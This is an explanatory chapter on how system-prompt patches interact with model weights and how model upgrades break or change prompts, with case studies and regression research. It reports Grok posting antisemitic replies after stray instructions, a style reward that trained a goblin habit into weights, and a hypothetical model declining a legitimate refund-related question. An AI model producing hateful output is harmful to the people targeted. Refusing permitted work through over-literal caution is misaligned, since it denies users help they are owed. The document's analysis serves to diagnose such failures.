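A second case at OpenAI was much less serious but easier to trace. After the release of GPT-5.1, the model began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT. The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy".

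The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. From these figures alone, one might have concluded that the prompt was the cause and that removing it would eliminate the goblins.

The prompt only partly explained the habit. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many answers mentioning these creatures in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which could have reinforced the habit.

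OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI patched the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without those lines, for users who want the goblins. The patch was readable and reversible, as prompt patches are supposed to be, but it was a stopgap. The habit remained in GPT-5.5's weights, and a lasting repair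 had to wait for a model trained without the faulty reward.

### Grok: instructions that nobody meant to send

In other cases the prompt itself caused the problem. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off Grok's replies that afternoon.

xAI later published an explanation, and *Groks instructies*, a web page in Dutch, reproduces it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code had accidentally added 11 outdated instructions to the text Grok received. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the text to see which ones mattered, and traced the behavior to three lines. Willison (2025) quotes them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another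 told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

People can easily read a prompt without being able to predict its effects. A careful reader might have worried about the first line, but the other two look harmless, and might have been for a chatbot that answered only polite questions. On X, according to xAI, those two lines led Grok to match the hateful posts it was replying to.

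xAI deleted the added instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also rewrote the surrounding system and added more monitoring. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it put the new system prompt on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

xAI said that deleting the text fixed the problem and that the underlying language model did not cause it. This explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed Grok's regular, published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt contained similar guidance but now required empirical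 evidence for such claims.

Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk himself blamed the weights. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He seems to have been discussing Grok's politics in general, so this doesn't contradict xAI's claim that deleting the lines ended the July 8 outburst. But a model's reply depends on both its prompt and its weights, and nobody outside xAI has shown that the same 11 lines would have caused such an outburst in a different model.

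The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in tests by the *New York Times*, xAI's updates, most of them simple prompt edits, had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

### Claude Code: a patch that caused a fault

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows how an ordinary, well-meant patch can go wrong. In March and April 2026, users complained that the tool had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16, it changed the system prompt.

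A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, so Anthropic added length limits to its prompt: 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words for a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After release, it ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each line did. On one of these tests, the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20, four days after adding them.

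A drop of 3% is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, a tester who gives each prompt its own random set of tasks needs about 2,900 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. A tester who gives both prompts the same tasks and counts the answers that change needs fewer, about 870 if a tenth of the answers change. Either way, the tasks have to be of a kind that the edit affects, and those in Anthropic's first set apparently were not.

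Users had noticed a decline, although they couldn't have separated the prompt's effect from that of the other two changes. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that the model had shifted from investigating a problem first toward editing code straight away. InfoQ adds that many of Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public one, which helps explain why the company was slow to notice the decline.

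Anthropic also undid the other two changes, and all three fixes were in place by April 20. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep checking the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model will go only to that model. Anthropic also plans longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

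### When a patch is a cure

Deleting a faulty instruction can cure a behavior if the instruction is causing it. Anthropic and xAI both tested this by removing the text and checking whether the behavior stopped. Deleting the Nerdy prompt would not have eliminated the goblins, because they also appeared in a model that had never had that prompt.

Adding an instruction fixes the underlying problem when the model lacked information that it could use. A model can't learn from other companies' policies whether this shop counts the thirtieth day, so that information belongs in the prompt permanently. GPT-4.1 Mini may have improved on IFBench for a similar reason. Its original prompt only asked it to answer the user's request, while the new one told it to list every constraint and check its draft against them. The change fixed 12 answers and broke two. But GPT-4o-mini gained much less from its own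 rewritten prompt, so a missing procedure isn't always the whole problem.

If a model's weights favor an unwanted behavior, an added instruction counteracts that tendency without removing it, and the behavior can return in cases the wording doesn't cover. Later in July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok 4, the next version, to avoid searching X or the web in certain cases. According to Willison, xAI later had to add the words "even when asked".

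The shop can run the same check on its own patch. If the prompt states the rule plainly and the model still refuses customers on the thirtieth day, a fourth or fifth rewording is unlikely to fix the problem reliably, and the shop would do better to count the days in ordinary code. If the added sentence does work, the engineer should store it with the emails that made it necessary, because its effect depends on the current weights and someone will have to retest it when the provider changes them.

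## Why retraining changes what a prompt does

When the provider replaces the weights, the shop's sentence about the thirtieth day stays the same, but the new model may respond to it differently. The shop's results sometimes get worse, but they can also hold steady or improve without the shop ever finding out that another prompt would now work even better.

### Regression and transfer gap

As in prompt optimization, π stands for a prompt and θ for a model's weights. S(π, θ) is the prompt's expected score on the kinds of email the shop receives, and π*(θ) is the prompt with the highest expected score for weights θ.

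The best prompt depends on the weights θ because retraining can change prompts' scores by different amounts. If one prompt gains more than another, their order can reverse.

Suppose the shop has written two prompts. Prompt A sets out the refund procedure step by step, while prompt B gives only the policy and a description of a good reply. On the old model, A scores 90 and B scores 84, so the shop uses A. On the new model, A scores 88 and B scores 93. If the shop keeps A, it scores 2 points less than it did before the change, which is a regression. It also scores 5 points less than it could with B. That shortfall is the transfer gap: how far an old prompt falls short, on the new model, of the best prompt for that model. Taking B as the best prompt for the new model:

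regression = S(A, θ_old) − S(A, θ_new) = 90 − 88 = 2

transfer gap = S(B, θ_new) − S(A, θ_new) = 93 − 88 = 5

A shop that keeps A can have either loss without the other, as two more invented models show.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Regression | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 84 | | |
| New model | 88 | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| New model, better with both prompts | 91 | 95 | None (a gain of 1) | 4 |
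| New model, worse with both prompts | 85 | 80 | 5 | 0 |

If A scores 91 on the new model, the shop's usual tests look fine and nobody has a reason to try B. If A scores 85 and is still the best prompt, rewriting it won't help, and the shop needs another model or some ordinary code. Rerunning the old prompt reveals a regression, but finding a transfer gap requires writing and testing a different prompt. Even then, the measured gap only compares the old prompt with the best one found so far.

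### Instructions that a new model follows more literally

Every prompt leaves things out, and a retrained model may infer less of what is missing than its predecessor did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* describes GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as following instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which inferred more freely what people meant. OpenAI therefore expected developers to need some prompt migration, which means revising and retesting existing prompts so an application works with a different model.

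Suppose the shop's prompt includes "Only discuss refunds", and a customer asks who pays the postage on a return. The old model answers because the question relates to a refund, but the new model declines. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an instruction too ambiguous for GPT-4.1.

Repairing a prompt often takes little work. According to OpenAI, one firm sentence clarifying the wanted behavior is almost always enough to correct GPT-4.1. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report that their search application failed 2% of its tests when they moved its prompts unchanged to GPT-4.1, and passed them all after they made the prompts more explicit.

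Newer models have kept this tendency. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that when a code-review prompt says "only report high-severity issues", the model may take the instruction literally and report fewer bugs, even though it finds real bugs at a high rate. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug and filtering the list in a separate step. A developer who counted only the reported bugs could easily conclude that the new model was worse at finding them.

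### Patches for faults that are gone

A prompt patch often counteracts a tendency in the model's weights. If retraining removes that tendency, the patch can overcorrect. Suppose the old model's replies run to 200 words, and the shop adds the instruction "be concise" to shorten them by 40%, to the 120 words it wants. The new model writes 120 words without being asked. If the instruction still shortens replies by 40%, customers get 72 words, which may not be enough to explain a refusal.

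GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, tends to write more concisely by default, so OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6.2* to revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they migrate.

The same thing happens with tools, the searches and other programs a model can call. Some earlier Claude models used tools too rarely, and developers responded with lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so such lines may make them use a tool too often. Anthropic recommends a plain "Use this tool when" instead. Opus 5 already checks its own work, and telling it to double-check its answers makes it check too much. Anthropic advises developers to delete such instructions and says this saves tokens with no loss in quality, though it gives no figures.

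Newer models don't always need less prompting. Anthropic still recommends asking its other current models to check their answers, and says this catches errors reliably. For long tasks on another recent model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers to make the checking explicit. So an instruction to check answers can waste money on one Claude model and still be good practice on another that Anthropic currently sells.

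OpenAI's advice has also changed direction between models. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommended three reminders: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before every tool call. Together they raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by close to 20%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* then advised against carrying over every old instruction, because older prompts often spell out the process for models that needed more help, which can add noise or make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. It also told developers to save words like "ALWAYS" and "must" for rules without exceptions. But for GPT-6.2, OpenAI once again offers a prompt that tells the model to persist until the task is finished, because the model may otherwise propose a next step and wait for approval.

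How much of an old prompt needs work depends on both the old model and the new one. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement", and to begin with the smallest prompt that does the job. But Anthropic says that Opus 5 performs well on existing prompts written for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and lists only the behaviors that most often need adjustment.

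The shop can narrow down which sentences to test by asking what each one is for. Facts such as the 30-day policy should stay. A sentence that tells the model to be brief, careful or persistent is more likely to have been added to correct a tendency of the old model, so the engineer should test the new model with and without it. Identifying a sentence's purpose is harder when several people have edited the prompt over two years, because often nobody remembers which failure led to each sentence.

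### Changed defaults

A default is what a model does when neither the prompt nor the request specifies a behavior. Developers come to rely on defaults without noticing, because they don't need to prompt for what the model already does.

Many current models reason before they answer, and a setting that Anthropic calls effort controls how much. Google changed the default from high in Gemini 3 Flash Preview to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it describes as faster, with very good results on a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* shows the same step down from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Gemini 3 is also less verbose by default, according to Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*.

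| Default | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | High (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) | Medium (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Reasoning effort | High (Claude Opus 5) | Medium (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Reasoning, if the request doesn't mention it | Off (Claude Opus 4.8) | On (Claude Opus 5) |
| Length of visible answers | Shorter (Claude Opus 4.8) | Longer (Claude Opus 5) |
| Length of visible answers | Longer (earlier OpenAI models) | Shorter (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

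If the shop moves to a model with a lower default and the model starts to miscount days, the engineer may blame the prompt when the setting is the cause. Running both models at the same explicit setting is a quick check, although "medium" on one model need not mean the same amount of reasoning as "medium" on another. Anthropic also says that lowering the effort on Opus 5 reduces how much the model thinks but doesn't reliably shorten what the customer sees.

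Default formatting also changes between models. Developers often tell a model to avoid bullet points and headings. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that a long instruction to avoid formatting can suppress structure that the content needs, such as numbered steps for returning a parcel.

The software between the application and the model may change along with the weights. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI places one kind of developer instruction after the input instead of before it. The model therefore receives the shop's unchanged text in a different order, which can affect its response. OpenAI had found that GPT-4.1 handled long documents best when the instructions came both before and after them, and that putting the instructions only before worked better than putting them only after. This may not hold for GPT-6.2, but a developer who followed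 the older advice has a reason to retest.

Other changes take away a technique altogether. The shop may have set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, close to zero to get more consistent replies. OpenAI no longer supports this setting on GPT-6.2, and for Gemini 3 Google strongly recommends leaving it at its default of 1.0. Some developers used to write the first few characters of Claude's reply to force it into a certain format. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has rejected such requests with an error message, which makes the change easy to notice.

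A prompt can also begin to cause refusals. Developers have long told models to write out their reasoning, both to get better answers and to see what went wrong. Anthropic warns that on Claude Fable 5 this instruction can trigger safeguards that block requests to extract the model's reasoning. The shop could still ask for a short explanation of a decision, including the two dates.

The providers trained and tested these models, so they know more about these changes than anyone else, but they also want customers to upgrade. Their guides are a good list of things to check, but they contain very few measurements, so a developer can't learn from them how often a given change will break a prompt. Anthropic tells developers to assume that a technique described for a specific model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

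### Equally accurate models that differ

Some changes won't be in any guide because the provider doesn't know about them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes one reason. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently on other inputs.

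In one experiment, researchers trained the same kind of image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted photographs, such as ones made coarse and blocky. The researchers could not tell from the ordinary test scores which classifiers would do well on the corrupted photographs.

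Suppose that in a provider's training and test data, every customer who missed a refund deadline also used the word "late". One training run produces a model that compares dates, and another produces a model that reacts to the word "late". Both get every test item right. A shop's system prompt includes the sentence "If the parcel arrived late, count from the day it arrived." The model that compares dates uses the sentence as the shop intended, but the other refuses too many refunds because the prompt puts the word "late" before every email.

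D'Amour and colleagues did not study system prompts, and every commercial model is more complex than the two in this example. It is still reasonable to infer that their result applies to prompts, because a customer's prompt is an unusual input that the provider has probably never tested, and equally good models can differ on such inputs. Real retraining also changes much more than the random numbers, since the provider usually adds data and revises its methods. A higher benchmark score for the new model is therefore weak evidence that the shop's prompt still works.

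### Sensitivity to wording and format

Retraining does more damage to prompts if models are sensitive to small differences in how a prompt is written, and early measurements suggested that they are. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the marks between a label and its text. On Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that a person would consider equivalent.

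Sclar and colleagues also tested whether similar prompt formats get similar scores. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports that when they changed a format in two small steps, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33% of cases. Chance alone would produce the same proportion, because three different scores can come in six orders, and two of those rise or fall throughout. An engineer who finds that one small edit helps therefore has no reason to expect that another edit in the same direction will help more.

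Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked on one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked on another, so the shop can't count on a format that works well now to work well after the model changes. If every model did best with the same formats, the shop could choose one and keep it, even though models are sensitive to format.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers scored answers. Some compared the probabilities a model gave to a few fixed answers, and others searched the reply for an exact string. If one prompt format leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write out the text of option B, a scorer that accepts only "B" marks the second reply wrong. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When a language model instead judged whether each answer had the right meaning, scores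 varied much less across templates, and the models' ranking became more stable.

This is a good objection to the older numbers, and anyone who quotes the 76 points should mention it. It matters less for applications that depend on exact wording than for research. If the shop's software issues a refund only when a reply contains the word "APPROVED", the reply "We're happy to refund you" gets the customer no money, however well a judge would score it. The software will keep requiring that word unless an engineer rewrites it.

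Vera Zúñiga avoided the scoring problem by using a test without right answers. He gave a small model two random tokens, had it add the most probable next token, and repeated this, keeping only the last two tokens of the chain in the input each time. Some of these chains end with one token repeating forever. He counted how many of 96 chains did so, first with nothing else in the input and then with a nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the two tokens.

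The same fragment had opposite effects on different models. The share of repeating chains rose from 21% to 98% on Falcon3-1B-Base and from 33% to 100% on Minerva-3B-base. On four other models, it started between 43% and 57% and fell below 2%. On one of those four, Qwen1.5-1.8B, a different fragment from the same source raised the share to 98%. Vera Zúñiga proposed several explanations based on the fragment alone or the model alone, but dropped each one after testing more texts or models. He concluded that the effect depends on the combination of fragment and model.

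The experiment supports the claim that bad scoring can't be the full explanation, but it is far from a working application. The models are small, and only two of them, Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, come from the same family. The fragment lowered the share on both. When Vera Zúñiga gave the models the last 16 tokens instead of two, four of the six stopped producing such chains, so he could not measure the effect in those four.

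### When training absorbs a prompt

A provider or developer can also move the effect of a prompt into the weights on purpose. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called this context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They used a long prompt of sample conversations to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless, then trained the model to respond the same way without the prompt.

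If C is the prompt, x the user's input and y the reply, the training lowers this quantity:

loss = KL( P_old(y | C, x) ‖ P_new(y | x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the old model approves a thirtieth-day refund 99% of the time with the shop's sentence in the prompt and 60% of the time without it. At the start of training, the loss on this email is about 0.46. As the loss approaches zero, the new model's approval rate without the sentence approaches 99%.

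*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) showed that a model can absorb instructions, worked examples and even step-by-step reasoning in this way. Requests become shorter because they no longer have to include this material. But nobody can delete an absorbed instruction as they could delete a sentence from a prompt. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, it has to retrain the model or add an instruction that contradicts what the model learned.

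The formula compares the new model without C to the old model with C, so it omits the case that matters for someone else's prompt, in which the new model still receives C. Repeating a plain fact, such as the length of the refund period, may do no harm, but if C asks for a warm tone, a model that is already warm may start to gush. Customers can't tell from the formula which will happen, and providers seldom publish enough about an update for customers to know whether it absorbed anything like their prompts.

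Other kinds of training can have a similar effect by accident. For example, OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy style helped train a tendency to mention goblins into the model's weights.

### Soft prompts and adapters

A developer with access to a model's weights can steer it in two other ways, and retraining affects both more severely than it affects text prompts.

A model turns each token of a text prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes with those vectors. A soft prompt consists of vectors supplied directly, which needn't match any words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few such vectors in front of the input and trained only them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A soft prompt with 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 numbers.

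An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues add the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the developer trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

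A text prompt survives retraining better than a soft prompt because both models have learned the language it is written in. The new model converts "thirty days" into its own vectors, which it has been trained to process. A soft prompt consists of vectors fitted to the old model. If the new model uses longer vectors, the soft prompt won't fit. If the length is the same but the provider has trained the model from scratch, the numbers no longer mean what they did. As a simplified example, a large first number might have made the old model's output more formal, while in the new model it is related to the past tense.

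An adapter has a related problem, because it stores changes to the old model's weights. Suppose one weight was 2, the task needed 3, and the adapter adds 1. If retraining has already moved the weight to 3, the adapter makes it 4. A prompt patch can overcorrect in the same way, but nobody can read an adapter and notice that it has become unnecessary. If the weight has a different role in the new model, adding 1 to it may do something unrelated to the task.

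| | Text prompt | Soft prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer stores | Words | Vectors for one model's input | Changes to one model's weights |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | No | No |
| New model of a different size | Still runs | Usually doesn't fit | Usually doesn't fit |
| New model of the same size, trained from scratch | Often still makes sense | Meaningless numbers | Changes to the wrong weights |
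| Old model after a little more training | Probably works | May still work | May still work |

The last row is an exception. A little more training may change the weights so little that old vectors and adapters still work roughly as intended, and trying them takes almost no effort. After a larger change, the developer normally has to train them again, which requires the original examples. A company that kept its adapter but deleted the customer emails used to train it will have to collect new ones.

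## What breaks when a model version is replaced

To find out what a new version breaks, a tester runs the old and new versions on the same inputs with the same settings and compares their answers. If nothing else has changed, any difference beyond ordinary randomness comes from the replacement.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a famous early comparison of model versions that many people misread. It tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In another test, GPT-4 wrote short programs, and the share that worked without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

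Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Neither version seemed to be doing the arithmetic. They concluded that the model's behavior (what it does with a particular prompt) had changed, but saw no evidence that it had lost capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt).

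They made a similar objection to the programming result. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, and those marks stopped the code from running. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code between the marks was correct.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the programs again. This time, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The June model wrote better programs, but nine out of ten would have failed in software that ran them without removing the extra text.

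The revised prime test, which added 500 composite numbers, is harder to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composite numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts, while Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, as high as the March version scored. This doesn't prove that the March version used the shortcut, and Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they read.

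One prompting technique did stop working. Telling the model to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and agreed that a change in behavior can break an application just as a loss of capability can. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

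The same update improved another application, a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It is part of LangChain, a popular software package for building on language models. With GPT-4, the program's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a format that LangChain couldn't read. GPT-3.5's score on the same task fell by almost nine points.

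Some answers would have changed without any update, because models answer partly at random. Chen and colleagues found that the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different opinions on 27% of the questions in a survey, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June).

### One update, four prompts

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) varied the prompt as well as the model version. They had five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family label online text as toxic or non-toxic. One prompt put a bare instruction before the text, and another put it after. A third added a description of toxicity, and a fourth added two worked examples. The test data were 1,000 general internet comments and 174 GitHub discussions.

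Ma and colleagues treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as a possible update. In 55% of cases, the update helped some prompts and hurt others. When OpenAI moved the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from its March to its June 2023 snapshot, accuracy on the general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples.

The best prompt could change too. On the general comments, the prompt that described toxicity worked best with the four older models. With the newest model, it scored 73.3%, while the prompt with worked examples scored 82.0%. A developer who kept using the description therefore had a transfer gap of at least 8.7 points.

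The effect of an update also depended on the text being tested. One update raised accuracy on the general comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

Accuracy on the general comments mostly measures how rarely a model flags harmless ones, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model scored with any prompt. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a score that depends on how well a model finds the toxic comments.

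Programmers rerun regression tests after every change to ordinary software and treat any new failure as a bug. Ma and colleagues identify three obstacles to doing this with a rented model. One is that individual answers change too often. On average, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in an update, and 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose still had at least one such regression. The researchers therefore propose testing groups of similar items, called slices, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set, so an average over all discussions would have understated the decline on toxic ones.

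Another obstacle is that the effect of an update depends on the prompt, so developers have to track prompt and model versions together. The last is randomness, which can make a test fail when nothing has changed. But randomness explains only some of the regressions. When Ma and colleagues ran each item 20 times, 63.8% of the regressions were on items where the model gave the same answer every time.

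### What a change in the average hides

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, as with Mitra and Mahmud's edited prompts.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 emails and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The same rise could come from fixing 100 old errors and making 60 new ones, fixing 40 and making none, or fixing all 200 and making 160.

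Researchers report the negative flip rate as a share of either all items or only the items that the old version got right. If the new version misclassifies 60 emails that the old version got right, the rate is 6% of all 1,000 emails, or 7.5% of the 800 that the old version got right. Anyone comparing studies has to check which rate each study uses. Dividing the first rate by the old version's accuracy gives the second (0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075).

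Flips occur even when accuracy doesn't change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. The negative flip rate was 5.2%, half of the disagreements. A provider could therefore break some customers' applications just by training the same model again.

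A more accurate new version has fewer errors, so it has less room for negative flips. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues use a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The relative rate divides the negative flip rate, here a share of all items, by the rate one would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In the shop's case the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8%, so a negative flip rate of 6% gives a relative rate of 47%. The new version breaks about half as many emails as an unrelated model with the same accuracy would.

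### Three OpenAI models, 50 runs per item

The 2023 studies covered models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they mostly ran each item once. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public benchmark items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected the 135,000 answers between July 30 and August 13, 2026. They sent all three models the same requests, with reasoning effort set to medium, and changed only the model's name.

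Five hundred of the items came from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and 100 were difficult olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The other 300 came from IFBench, the test of precise format rules.

For each item, Xu and Wu compared how many of the 50 answers were right before and after an upgrade. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the upgrade had no effect. If an item goes from 40 right answers to 25, that probability is about 0.3%. With hundreds of items, some will look different by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if it passed the corrected test and its success rate shifted by at least 20 percentage points.

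| Upgrade | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | 63.4% | 65.7% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | 45.7% | 53.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | 62.8% | 64.6% | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | 65.7% | 67.1% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | 53.0% | 48.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
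| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | 64.6% | 60.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | 63.4% | 67.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | 45.7% | 48.9% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | 62.8% | 60.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Some items got better and others got worse in every row. In the six rows where accuracy rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the items became reliably worse. On IFBench, upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised accuracy by 1.9 points but made 25 of the 300 items worse.

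To check that their method didn't create these changes, Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the two versions' answers to each item and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item counted as changed.

The shop can't use these percentages to predict what share of its emails will change. Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected several well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, for having too few items with mixed results. If the shop's emails are mostly easy for every version, a smaller share of them will change. The study also covers only one company's models.

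IFBench has a strict score and a loose score that allows small departures from the required format. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the loss came from such departures. A person reading the answers might not notice them, but software that needs an exact format could fail, as it did in 2023 when GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs.

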